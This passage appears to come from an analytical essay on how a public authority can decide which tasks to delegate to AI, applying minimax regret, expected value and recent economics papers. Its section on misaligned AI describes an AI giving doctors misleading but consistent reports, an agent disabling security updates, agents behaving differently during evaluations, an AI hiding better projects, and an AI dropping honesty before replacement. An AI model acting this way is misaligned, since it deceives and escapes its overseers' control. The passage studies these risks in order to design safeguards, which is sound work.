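The authority will probably want to hand over several tasks. If it is using expected value, it can rank the tasks singly and work down the list, provided that payoffs add up, meaning that each task earns the same amount whatever else the AI is doing. The expected value of a set is then the sum of its members' expected values, so the authority should hand over every task with a positive one. With probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% for reliable AI, visible errors and hidden errors, all four tasks qualify. Their combined expected value is 17.3 million a year, but they would lose 55 million a year if the AI made hidden errors.

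The shortcut fails for rules based on the worst case, because losses that are tolerable separately can occur together. Permit summaries could lose 1 million and flood forecasts could lose 4 million, so each passes alone under a loss limit of 4.5 million. But both losses come from hidden errors, so handing over both tasks could lose 5 million, which exceeds the limit.

### When the best task is not in the best set

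Suppose again that the law bars AI from switching the grid. Flood forecasts are then the best single task under minimax regret. If the authority may hand over any combination of the other three tasks, it has eight sets to compare, with these regrets:

| Tasks handed over | AI reliable | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| A: permit summaries | 19 | 5 | 1 | 19 |
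| B: flood forecasts | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C: capacity plan | 11 | 5 | 10 | **11** |
| A and B | 12 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| A and C | 7 | 3 | 11 | **11** |
| B and C | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The capacity plan alone and the capacity plan plus permit summaries tie under minimax regret, and neither set contains flood forecasts. When payoffs add up, a set's regret in any state is the missed gains from tasks left out plus the losses from tasks included. The capacity plan alone is large enough to nearly balance missed gains and possible losses. Adding flood forecasts to it raises the possible loss to 14 million. The authority can break the tie by choosing the set with permit summaries, since they lower regret by 4 million and 2 million in two states and raise it by only 1 million in the other.

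Deciding on each task separately gives yet another answer. Handing over the capacity plan risks a regret of 10 million and keeping it risks 12 million, so a department responsible only for that plan would hand it over. The permits department would also hand over its task, since that risks 1 million rather than 4 million, and so would the floods department, which would risk 4 million rather than 7 million. All three tasks would then go to the AI, and the largest regret would be 15 million.

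Anderson and Zachary show the same effect with two identical projects. Each costs 3 in one scenario if the planner carries it out, and 4 in the other scenario if the planner does not. Minimax regret approves either project when it is considered alone, because 3 is less than 4. When the two are considered together, the worst-case cost is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so minimax regret approves one and rejects the other.

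Approving one of the two projects is a reasonable hedge for someone who wants to limit the worst shortfall, though it looks arbitrary and no probabilities would make it strictly the best choice. A planner using expected value would approve both if the second scenario's probability were above three-sevenths, and neither if it were below. With seven such projects, minimax regret means approving four, which limits the largest regret to 12 in either scenario. The answer therefore depends on whether one office decides or several do, so if the authority uses minimax regret at all, it should put every task on one list.

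A project that the planner rejects can also settle the fate of another, which is the menu dependence of minimax regret in a new form. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects, which save these amounts (a minus sign means an extra cost):

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Project Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Project Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

The planner picks Y alone if all three tasks are available, with a largest regret of 2, but picks X and Y together if Z is unavailable, with a largest regret of 1. Z changes the choice because it could save another 2 in scenario 3, which raises the regret there of every set without it. X and Y together do worse in that scenario than Y alone, so their largest regret is higher than Y's when Z is available.

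Something similar happens if the law allows AI to switch the grid. The authority then has sixteen sets of tasks to choose from, and under minimax regret it picks permit summaries, flood forecasts and the capacity plan, with a largest regret of 20 million. Grid switching stays with people either way, but listing it as an option brings flood forecasts into the chosen set. Measuring regret from the median payoff does not fix this. The authority then picks permit summaries and flood forecasts if grid switching is off the list, and adds the capacity plan if it is on the list.

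Minimax regret is also more sensitive to the list of scenarios for whole projects than for continuous amounts, where a few extreme scenarios usually determine the answer. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which minimax regret rejects all three projects. Deleting any one scenario changes the choice, and each deletion leads to a different set of projects.

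### Handing over part of a task

The authority can hedge more finely if it can divide a task between people and AI. The diversification that Manski recommends, which gave the AI 80% of the permit summaries, works for any task that gains g when the AI is good and loses l when it is bad, in proportion to the share x that the AI does. Minimax regret then gives

x = g/(g + l), with a largest regret of gl/(g + l).

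Using the capacity plan's payoffs for reliable AI and for hidden errors, the share to hand over is 12/22, or about 55%. The largest regret is then 5.45 million, compared with 10 million for handing over the whole plan and 12 million for keeping it.

With several tasks, the best shares depend on which of them the authority can divide:

| Tasks the authority can divide | Choice | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
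| None | C, or A and C | 11 |
| All, each decided separately | 80% of A, 64% of B, 55% of C | 8.8 |
| All, decided together | All of A and B, 32% of C | 8.2 |
| A and B only, decided together | All of C, 20% of A | 10.2 |

When every task is divisible, the authority should start with the one that gains most per unit of possible loss. Permit summaries gain 4 for each 1 they could lose, flood forecasts gain 1.75 and the capacity plan gains 1.2. The authority therefore hands over all of the first two and only as much of the capacity plan as balances the regrets. But if the plan is all or nothing, the authority hands over no flood forecasts, so the decision about forecasts depends on whether the plan can be divided.

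The formula suits a capacity plan less well than permits, because power lines cross district boundaries and half a plan may be worth much less than half as much as a whole one. For grid switching, the formula gives the AI a one-third share, which could be dangerous. If one wrong order can black out the region, an AI issuing a third of the orders could still cause most of the 40 million loss. In the extreme case, any share exposes the authority to the whole loss, so dividing the task gives up gains without adding protection. Dividing a task also adds overheads, since the authority must pay for the AI system and keep enough trained staff to do the rest.

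### A shortlist of fixed size

Sometimes the authority wants a shortlist to study before it commits, for example when it has the money to run two pilots. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) proposes a rule for picking at most k options, because some standard rules fail to exclude any options when a planner allows a range of probabilities.

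Their rule considers how much the planner could lose by being restricted to the shortlist. For each option on the shortlist, they find the largest expected advantage that any option left off it could have, under any probabilities the planner allows. The planner chooses the shortlisted option for which that advantage is smallest, and the rule picks the shortlist that makes it as small as possible. The chosen shortlist always contains at least one option that no rival beats under every allowed set of probabilities, but it may also include weaker ones.

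The best shortlists of different sizes need not overlap. In an example with five options and three states, the best single option is a compromise that does fairly well everywhere, yielding 5, 4 and 3, with a worst regret of 3. The best pair doesn't include it. Instead, it consists of two specialists, one yielding 6, 3 and 1 and the other 2, 7 and 4, and the worst regret falls to 1.4. A planner who adds one option at a time can therefore miss the best shortlist.

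If the authority has two pilot slots, uses the four engineers' probabilities and leaves out grid switching, the rule picks flood forecasts and the capacity plan. If it then proceeds with flood forecasts, permit summaries could beat them by at most 0.6 million a year, and only if the most pessimistic engineer is right. This pair differs from the capacity plan and permit summaries, which tied for first place above, because the two rules serve different purposes. The authority will eventually use only one task from the shortlist, so it doesn't matter that both could lose money in the same state.

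### Gradual adoption

A planner who starts with the best single task may be unable to reach the best set later. If the authority hands over flood forecasts first and cannot take them back, the best set it can still reach is flood forecasts and permit summaries, which has a largest regret of 12 million instead of 11 million. But handing over tasks gradually lets the authority stop when something goes wrong. Anderson and Zachary deliberately leave this out by assuming that the planner decides everything at once.

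Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the timing for a whole economy. Each sector uses an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether there will be one, but each year without it makes people more optimistic. If it happens, sectors go back to the old technology where they can, and some find that they can't. A planner who cares only about expected value should adopt the new technology in a sector when

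αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain, where Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the value a stuck sector loses from then on, including damages δ. Future years are discounted at the rate ρ, and the two qualities grow at the rates g_O and g_N.

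If sectors differ only in their damages, the least dangerous should adopt first, and the others should follow as μ falls. Irreversibility is the only reason to wait, because if η were zero, the right side would be zero and every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was better.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the new technology improves faster, because the damages grow with its capabilities. In sectors where the damages are smaller than the output, faster improvement speeds up adoption. Both figures assume that the two technologies start out equally good, so switching gains nothing at first. The authority's tasks would bring benefits from the first year, so it has no reason to copy a 40-year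 schedule.

The condition becomes simpler for tasks with constant payoffs. Suppose a task gains g a year until trouble appears and loses l a year afterwards if the authority is stuck with it. The task should go over once

μ < ρg/(ληl).

The order therefore depends on g/(ηl), the gain divided by the loss times the chance of getting stuck with it. If every task is equally hard to take back, the order is permit summaries, flood forecasts, the capacity plan and grid switching, the same ranking by gain per unit of loss that decided which divisible tasks to fill first. But if the authority dismisses the staff who summarise permits while its forecasters keep their skills, the chance of getting stuck might be 90% for permit summaries and 20% for flood forecasts. Permit summaries would then score 4.4 and flood forecasts 8.75, so flood forecasts should go first. The authority can lower the chance of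 getting stuck by keeping trained people and negotiating contracts it can leave.

The rule is too permissive when applied to grid switching. With Acemoglu and Lensman's values for the other quantities and a 4% discount rate, it would allow switching whenever the chance of a coming disaster was below 80%. Their model counts damage only in sectors that cannot switch back, but a blackout does its damage before anyone can switch back.

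Firms may choose a quite different order for themselves. A firm considers its own losses, and Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the sectors most dangerous to society can be among the safest for the firms in them. Disinformation, for example, might harm democracy while earning money for social media companies. A uniform tax on the new technology delays adoption but cannot change its order, whereas barring the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can change it. The authority faces a similar problem on a smaller scale if it lets departments volunteer, because a department may ignore losses that fall on residents. Adoption is uneven in practice. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found that 21% of these large American companies used AI in production or more deeply in 2025, and that two-thirds of those were technology firms. They did not measure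 potential damage, so their findings cannot be used to judge whether this order is safe.

### What early handovers teach

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. In his two-period model, wider adoption of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover a harm before the second.

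Flood forecasts can illustrate Gans's results. Suppose the authority is planning for two years without discounting. The AI either is reliable and gains 7 million a year, or makes hidden errors and loses 4 million a year. If the authority will learn nothing, it should hand the task over when the chance of hidden errors is below 64%. If a full year of use would reveal the errors and the authority could then take the task back, it should accept a chance of up to 78%, because it could avoid a second bad year. (Gans's published formula for this threshold has a minus sign where his proof implies a plus, and these figures use the plus.) If it could never take the task back, it should hand over everything only when the chance is below 47%. At 60%, the best plan is to start with about 58% of the work, because a partial handover provides information while leaving less work stuck with a bad system.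 Expected value by itself never favours dividing a task in this way.

The argument for moving fast depends on errors becoming visible. A year of using AI for flood forecasts might well expose a bad system, since each forecast can be compared with actual river levels. But mistakes in an AI-written capacity plan could take a decade to appear, so a year of using it would probably expose very little.

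Handing over one task can teach the authority about another only if the AI's performance on the two is related. The authority's table assumes this by putting all tasks in the same state, so a well-audited year of permit summaries would reveal whether the AI makes hidden errors everywhere. Suppose the authority can take back permit summaries but not flood forecasts or the capacity plan. With probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, holding back the forecasts and the plan for a year costs 10.55 million in expected gains. Afterwards the authority avoids a 15% chance of losing 14 million a year, which is worth 2.1 million a year, so the delay pays for itself after a little over five years of further use. If success with permits is no evidence about floods or capacity, the authority gives up the 10.55 million and learns nothing it can use.

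### Mistakes that nobody can repair

Trial and error is a poor way to learn about tasks where a single error could be irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try everything and see what works. Those guarantees concern average regret, which can shrink towards zero even while serious mistakes continue. When harm is irreparable, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period matters. If each switching order has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of getting through 10,000 orders safely is about 37%.

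Plaut and colleagues therefore let the AI ask a mentor, such as an experienced engineer, what to do. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the AI's. They show that, in general, an AI that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But they also give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero over time, provided the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting.

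The positive result also assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, so that an action the mentor would take in one case is nearly as safe in a case close to it. Handing over permit applications first would therefore not prepare a switching agent for a storm on the network, because even thousands of applications would include no situation close to one. The authority should expect to train that agent on its engineers' own decisions, and it should keep those engineers available after the handover, when it might be most tempted to save their salaries.

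### Two papers on pacing AI

Two November 2026 papers by Li Gan, a different economist from Gans, study related choices for the companies that build AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) supposes that a regulator must fix how an AI company divides its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. The starting division is 50% for research that makes models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan assumes that this division leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the results depend on that assumption and are not estimates of the danger.

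Gan considers 13 states of the technology. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as expected. In others, its findings become less useful as models improve, or it speeds up capability research as a side effect. A division's regret is its chance of catastrophe minus that of the best division for the true state, in percentage points. Every candidate division must also stay within limits on delay and on lost services to customers in all 13 states.

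If customers can use the computing power that capability research frees when it ends, safety research's share under minimax regret rises to 14.5%, with the increase taken from customers, and capability research stays at 50%. The largest regret is 5.9 points, all of it from the three states where safety research also speeds up capabilities. Knowing in advance whether that side effect exists would cut the largest regret to zero, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

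The calculation also shows that a division can have low regret and still carry a high chance of catastrophe. In a state where the danger continues after the period of rapid development, the chosen division has a 99.25% chance of catastrophe, but its regret is zero because no feasible division on Gan's list does better.

This method fits the authority's choice of shares better than its choice of order, because Gan's regulator divides one resource once and never decides which activity should start first. The authority can still use the practice of finding out which unknown would change the choice before paying to investigate any of them. It could start by investigating whether the capacity plan is divisible, since that determines whether flood forecasts go to the AI.

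The companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), is closer to the question of order. It asks when a company should stop and learn before building a more capable model. If development afterwards follows the same path as before, a pause lowers the total danger when

mA > w.

Here m is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces all later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, m is about 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a short pause removes roughly 50 times as much danger as it adds. This advantage disappears by about month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little of the scenario remains for research to make safer. If researchers learn nothing during a pause, m is zero and the pause only adds danger.

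Gan also works out when a company can promise to stay under a monthly limit on danger while finishing no more than a year late. The company can keep both promises by spending that year on learning and then developing as planned, if the first model is under the limit before any learning and the year's lessons, together with safety research done along the way, keep every later model under it. This must hold even if safety research is as unproductive as the regulator thinks possible. In the scenario, safety research must be at least 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate for this plan to work. Below 57%, no plan could keep both promises.

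The authority can make the same comparison between one handover and the next. Here A is the expected loss from the remaining tasks, m is the fraction of that loss that a period of learning would prevent, and w must include the gains the authority gives up by waiting. The earlier calculation about permit summaries has this form, with 10.55 million as the cost of waiting. The requirement about the first model also applies to the first task, which should be one whose failure the authority could bear even if it had learned nothing yet. Permit summaries meet this requirement, but grid switching does not. AI models improve in a fixed sequence, whereas the authority can reorder its tasks. It can use the condition to decide when to pause, but it still needs one of the earlier rules to choose the next task.

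Gan's results on timing depend on how long knowledge lasts. If lessons from the first model protect all later ones, learning at the start is best. If half of that protection fades over the period and research on later models is three times as productive, the best time for a year's pause is a little after month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at the start. Lessons from permit summaries are likely to fade similarly before the authority considers grid switching, so the authority would do better to save some of its testing budget for a trial in the control room just before that handover.

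## When the AI itself may be misaligned

The AI failures discussed so far have mostly been mistakes. A misaligned AI, whose effective objective differs from the planner's, can also fail without making a mistake. Better information usually reduces error, so a flood model that confuses two rivers improves when engineers connect more gauges. But if the model is misaligned, more gauges could also help it identify where a missing warning would do the most harm.

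An AI can be misaligned without being malicious. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies (2026), describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might disable security updates because they cause reboots, and the better it knew which updates cause them, the more protection it could remove.

The first version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows how giving a misaligned AI more data can do harm. A risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. Treating a patient scores 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating scores zero. The AI receives data that split the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly the people who need treatment. If an aligned AI reports this, the doctors treat only that group, and the average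 score across all patients is 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report fits everything the doctors know. They treat the whole larger group, and the average score is −0.6. Without the extra data, they would have treated nobody and scored zero.

### Quotas and limits on information

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in the current version of *Friend or Foe*, study what a designer can do about this without being able to check the AI's reasoning. The designer divides cases into groups and knows each group's base rate p, the share of cases in which acting would help. Without AI, the best policy is to act on everyone in groups where p is above 1/2 and on nobody in the others. The designer does not know whether the AI is aligned, or how any further data relate to success, but has two controls:

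- **A quota.** The designer fixes the share r of each group that will receive treatment, and the AI picks the individuals. Counting treatments is easy even when nobody can tell whether each one was right. In the example above, a quota of 40% would have limited the loss to 0.4 per patient.
- **Limits on inputs.** The designer gives the AI only data that keep every patient's estimated chance of success between a floor and a ceiling. With a floor of 1/3, for instance, the data cannot single out any set of patients of whom fewer than a third would benefit. Designers might do this by banning some inputs or making others coarser.

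Each combination of controls has a best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as the limits allow, and a worst case, in which the AI minimises the designer's payoff and the data help it do so. The designer ranks the combinations by the Hurwicz criterion, a weighted average of the two payoffs with weight η on the worst case and 1 − η on the best.

Fudenberg and Liang's worked example uses a base rate of 4/9 and an η of 5/8. The table below gives the results for 900 patients, of whom 400 would benefit. The two middle rows, which change one control at a time, come from applying their formulas.

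| Data the AI may use | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 400 | 400 | −400 | −100 |
| Unrestricted | 150 | 150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| Floor of 1/3 | 400 | 67 | −133 | −58 |
| Floor of 1/3 | 150 | 150 | −50 | **25** |

The first score is −1/9 per patient and the last is 1/36. Treating nobody scores zero, so the AI is worth using only in the last row.

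The quota is 150 because the floor allows at most 150 patients to be certain to benefit. If those 150 benefit and the other 750 each have a one-third chance, 400 benefit in total, which matches the base rate. A larger quota would make even an aligned AI treat doubtful cases. The floor also means that a third of a misaligned AI's worst picks still benefit, so its 150 patients would include 50 successes and 100 failures. That is a loss of one-third per patient, while an aligned AI gains 1 per patient.

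A quota cannot improve the odds in this way. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when inputs are unrestricted, each extra unit of best-case gain comes with one more unit of worst-case loss. So a designer who gives the worst case less than half the weight should use the full quota, r = p, and one who gives it more than half should exclude the AI.

For base rates below 1/2, the best floor is

1 − √[(1 − p)/(2η)],

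provided that η is between (1 − p)/2 and 1/[2(1 − p)]. Below that range the designer should leave the data unrestricted, and above it the designer should not use the AI. With a base rate of 4/9, the range runs from about 0.28 to 0.9. There should be no ceiling, because the designer wants the AI to find patients who clearly need treatment. For base rates above 1/2, the designer would otherwise treat everyone, so the AI's job is to find people to spare. The best design then has a ceiling and no floor, which lets the data identify clear harm but not clear benefit.

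### Which cases should go first

Under Fudenberg and Liang's ordering theorem, a designer who sets the best quota and input limits for each of several groups should delegate first in the group whose base rate is closest to 1/2, the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Less cautious designers also delegate in groups with base rates further from 1/2. The last column below applies Fudenberg and Liang's cutoff, 1/(1 + 2δ), to their three age groups, where δ is the distance between a group's base rate and 1/2.

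| Age group | Base rate | Distance from 1/2 | Delegate if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Suppose the designer gives the AI very little discretion in a group with a base rate below 1/2, by setting the floor just under p and the quota at a handful of patients. An aligned AI picks patients who are sure to benefit and gains 1 for each. A misaligned AI can do no worse than pick patients whose chance of success is about p, which loses (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, for each. Delegation is worthwhile if

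(1 − η) × 1 > η × (1 − 2p).

The possible loss per patient treated is only 1/9 for the youngest group. It is 0.8 for the oldest, because that group's average is 1/10 and the floor cannot be higher than the average. In the middle group, not treating a patient saves 1 if treatment would have harmed them, but loses 0.4 if they have an average chance.

The AI can help more where cases are evenly split, but a misaligned AI can also do more harm there. With unrestricted inputs the two effects cancel exactly, so all three groups would have the same cutoff of 1/2 and there would be no order. The order therefore depends on restricting what the AI learns, and the theorem matters only to a designer who can control that. With equal stakes, the designer must also give the worst case more than half the weight for the theorem to matter, since anyone less cautious should delegate in all three groups.

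If a success gains β and a failure loses α, treatment is worthwhile when the base rate p exceeds t = α/(α + β), which is 1/2 only when the stakes are equal. Fudenberg and Liang rank groups by (t − p)/(1 − p) if p is below both t and 1/2, and by (p − t)/p if p is at least as large as both, with the smallest values first. If a failure loses twice what a success gains, t is 2/3 and the scores become 0.05 for ages 40–75, 0.40 for ages 18–39 and 0.63 for the over-75s, so the middle group now goes first. Fudenberg and Liang do not work out the best limits for groups with base rates between 1/2 and t.

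### The same choice under minimax regret

Fudenberg and Liang do not apply minimax regret to this model, but it gives a noticeably different answer. Suppose the inputs are unrestricted and p is below 1/2. If the AI is aligned, the best quota is p, so a smaller quota r misses out on p − r. If it is misaligned, the best quota is zero, so a quota of r loses r. For quotas up to p, the largest regret is

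max(p − r, r),

which is smallest when r = p/2. With a base rate of 4/9, the quota is 2/9, or 200 of the 900 patients, and the largest regret is 200. A Hurwicz designer with the same data would treat either 400 patients or none. As with the partial handovers in the previous section, minimax regret favours a hedge.

Input limits improve the hedge by letting the designer treat more people with a lower maximum regret. With a floor of τ, the largest quota that an aligned AI can fill with certain successes is (p − τ)/(1 − τ). If the designer uses that quota, the regret is p − r when the AI is aligned and r(1 − 2τ) when it is misaligned. The two are equal when τ = p/2 and r = p/(2 − p). For the 900 patients, the floor is 2/9 and the quota is about 257, which reduces the maximum regret from 200 to 143.

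In this version, a minimax-regret designer delegates on a limited scale in every group from the start, whereas a cautious Hurwicz designer starts with one group. With equal stakes, balancing the two regrets across all the groups gives the same design a Hurwicz designer would choose at some weight below 1/2. Every cutoff in the ordering theorem is above 1/2 (or equal to it, in the extreme case), so each group gets some delegation.

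### How much depends on the assumptions

The AI in this model is either perfectly aligned or perfectly hostile, and it knows exactly how the data relate to success. Real systems usually fall between these extremes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most current agents probably have no hidden agenda, although alignment problems can still make them behave badly. Herrmann and colleagues found that delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational when misalignment is moderate. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work.

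*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines one kind of partial alignment. In the authority's terms, suppose the right amount of new power capacity lies between 0 and 1. The AI knows the right amount but always prefers to build b more. The authority knows b, at least roughly, but has no probabilities for the right amount. Its regret is the square of the gap between the amount it builds and the right amount.

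If the authority uses a fixed rule, it should let the AI choose any amount from 0 to 1 when b is at most 1/2, which limits regret to b². When b is larger, it should ignore the AI and build 1/2, which limits regret to 1/4. An AI that overbuilds by 0.1 (b = 0.1) would therefore get full discretion, with a maximum regret of 0.01. A designer would give much less discretion to an AI that might be hostile.

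Setting the AI's limits at random does better than any fixed rule. When b is 1/2, the largest expected regret falls from 1/4 to 3/16 if the authority builds 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the AI choose any amount from 1/2 to 1. The best possible rule reduces it to about 0.166. That rule always offers a default of about 0.41, sometimes also offers a range of larger amounts starting no lower than 0.59, and never allows anything between the two. The gap stops the AI from adding a little extra capacity when demand is low. However, a public authority may find it hard to explain to residents why it set the limits for a power station at random.

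The authority should also choose η, the weight on the worst case, with care. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a related problem in which an adviser is truthful with a known probability and otherwise can say anything. If η is similarly read as the probability that the AI is hostile, the worked example's value of 5/8 is very pessimistic. With equal stakes, an authority that puts the probability at 5% should delegate in every group. But if a failure does 40 times as much harm as a success does good, the cutoff for a group with a base rate of 40% is about 4%, so the same authority should not delegate in that group.

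Fudenberg and Liang also assume a single decision. If decisions were repeated, a designer could learn from the results whether the AI is aligned, which might justify delegating some tasks early as a test. They point to a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues that proposes testing an AI without revealing which tasks are real. If the AI has imperfect recall and faces enough tests, a misaligned system either eventually reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection. The method depends on the AI being unable to tell tests from real work, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations.

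An AI's good record protects the user less when the relationship is about to end. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user repeatedly decides whether to rely on an AI that reports how confident it is. In the final period, the AI gains nothing from honesty because its reputation can no longer affect future decisions. The user may still reasonably delegate if the AI has a strong enough reputation for ability, but should not treat its stated confidence as evidence. Something similar could happen if an agent learned that its operator was about to replace it.

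Base rates may be the biggest difficulty in practice. Suppose the designer thinks the rate is 4/9 and sets the floor at 1/3 and the quota at 150, but only 35% of the 900 patients would really benefit. An aligned AI could find at most 22 or 23 certain successes and would have to fill the rest of the quota with patients who have a one-third chance, so the designer would lose 20 overall. Making the quota only an upper limit would avoid this loss, because an aligned AI could stop early, though a misaligned one could still use the whole quota. The limits on inputs are also hard to set, because the designer has to know how informative the data could be without knowing what they show. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as free choices and leave it to others to derive them from real data.

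### Least settled or best understood

The ordering theorem seems to contradict official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to consider agents only when they have clearly defined the intended outcomes and can test, monitor and manage the risks.

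Suppose the regional authority lets an AI decide which building applications can skip a site visit. Past inspections show that 95% of garden sheds would pass, 55% of house extensions and 5% of fuel stores. If right and wrong decisions have equal stakes, the theorem implies that the authority should start with house extensions. It can already be right 95% of the time on the other two without any AI, by skipping every visit for sheds and making every visit for fuel stores. The rule "best understood first" might suggest starting with sheds instead.

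But house extensions are well understood in the sense the theorem requires, because the authority has inspected thousands and knows how often they pass, but cannot tell in advance which ones will. An unfamiliar type of building whose pass rate might be anywhere from 10% to 90% would not qualify, even though the midpoint of that range is 50%. The authority should therefore first limit the list to cases whose pass rates are reliably known, then start with those whose outcomes are least certain.

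The cutoff also has to account for the damage a wrong decision can do. If the harm from wrongly skipping a visit to a fuel store is 50 times the benefit of correctly skipping one, the cutoff for fuel stores drops from 53% to about 2%. This agrees with the official advice to start with low-risk work.

The official advice is safer when the AI can do more than choose from a fixed set of cases. A quota on skipped visits limits the harm from a system that can only mark applications, but not from an agent that can also read staff passwords or change the inspection records. The advice also makes more sense if the first handover is mainly meant to show how the AI behaves. Sheds may offer worse odds than extensions, but the right answer for sheds is almost settled, so the authority can check the AI's choices against it. Fudenberg and Liang's model leaves out this benefit because it covers only a single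 decision.

The theorem is more useful for choosing cases within a task than for ranking the authority's four tasks. Permit work involves thousands of similar decisions with results that can be counted. A capacity plan written every five years has no comparable base rate, and one bad switching order can do far more harm than another. For those two tasks, the authority would have to invent the numbers the theorem requires.

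### When the AI proposes the projects

An AI that helps write the capacity plan may have a different kind of power, because it decides which projects the authority hears about. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) studies an agent that knows which projects are available and can hide some but cannot invent any. The principal sees what each proposed project is worth to both sides, then picks one or none.

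Suppose projects can be worth up to 10 million to the authority. The AI's objective strongly favours a power station worth 5 million and gives no credit to an energy-saving programme worth 10 million. If the authority approves the power station whenever the AI proposes it, the AI can hide the programme, and the authority forgoes 5 million. If the authority always rejects the power station, it forgoes 5 million whenever nothing else is available. No fixed rule can guarantee a largest regret below 5 million, but approving every project worth at least 5 million guarantees that regret never exceeds that amount.

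If the AI can propose several projects, a lottery halves the largest regret. The authority approves the power station half the time when the AI proposes it alone, and picks each project half the time when the AI proposes both. The AI loses nothing by revealing the energy-saving programme, because the power station's chance is the same either way. The authority's expected regret is 2.5 million in both cases. Guo and Shmaya prove that two proposals are enough to achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret: the project the agent would have proposed alone and the principal's favourite.

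If the AI can propose only one project, a lottery helps only when the AI gains something from every project. Suppose its least favourite project is worth at least half as much to it as its favourite. Under the best rule, the authority approves any project worth at least 6.7 million to it. It approves the rest with a probability between 1/2 and 1, which is lower for the projects the AI gains most from. This limits the authority's regret to about 3.3 million. The authority sometimes rejects a useful project under this rule, to discourage the AI from hiding better ones.

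The authority also has to keep its word. If the AI proposes both projects, the authority will be tempted to choose the energy-saving programme every time, and an AI that expects this will propose only the power station. Guo and Shmaya show that a principal who can commit to rejecting projects, but not to choosing the worse of two, does no better than if the agent could propose only one project. In the power station example, the largest regret is then 5 million again.

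Fudenberg and Liang's designer cannot tell whether the AI's picks are good, so it controls their number and the data behind them. Guo and Shmaya's principal can judge each proposal accurately, so its only concern is the projects it never sees. Their rule also requires knowing how much the AI's objective favours each project, which is difficult when that objective is in doubt. The authority could use a simpler version of the idea by requiring the AI to submit at least two different projects and having its engineers value each one. This would help only if the engineers can value projects reliably, and a misaligned AI could still comply by submitting a weak second project.

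## Verification and the limits set by task complexity

Verification means checking an AI's output before or after acting on it. Any such check, including valuing the AI's proposals, costs money and can miss errors, so verification is another option for the authority's table, with its own cost and failure rate.

### Why a worker stops checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to use AI for a task and how carefully to check the result. Their model uses these symbols:

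- d is the probability that the worker gives the task to the AI, and s is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1.
- p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI get the task right.
- φ(s) is the chance that the worker spots an AI error with effort s. It also depends on α, the worker's skill at checking.
- C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of running the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking.
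- b is what the worker gains from success, and ℓ is what the worker loses from failure.

A worker who spots an error redoes the task by hand and may still get it wrong. The chance of success P and the total cost C are then

P = (1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w]

C = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w].
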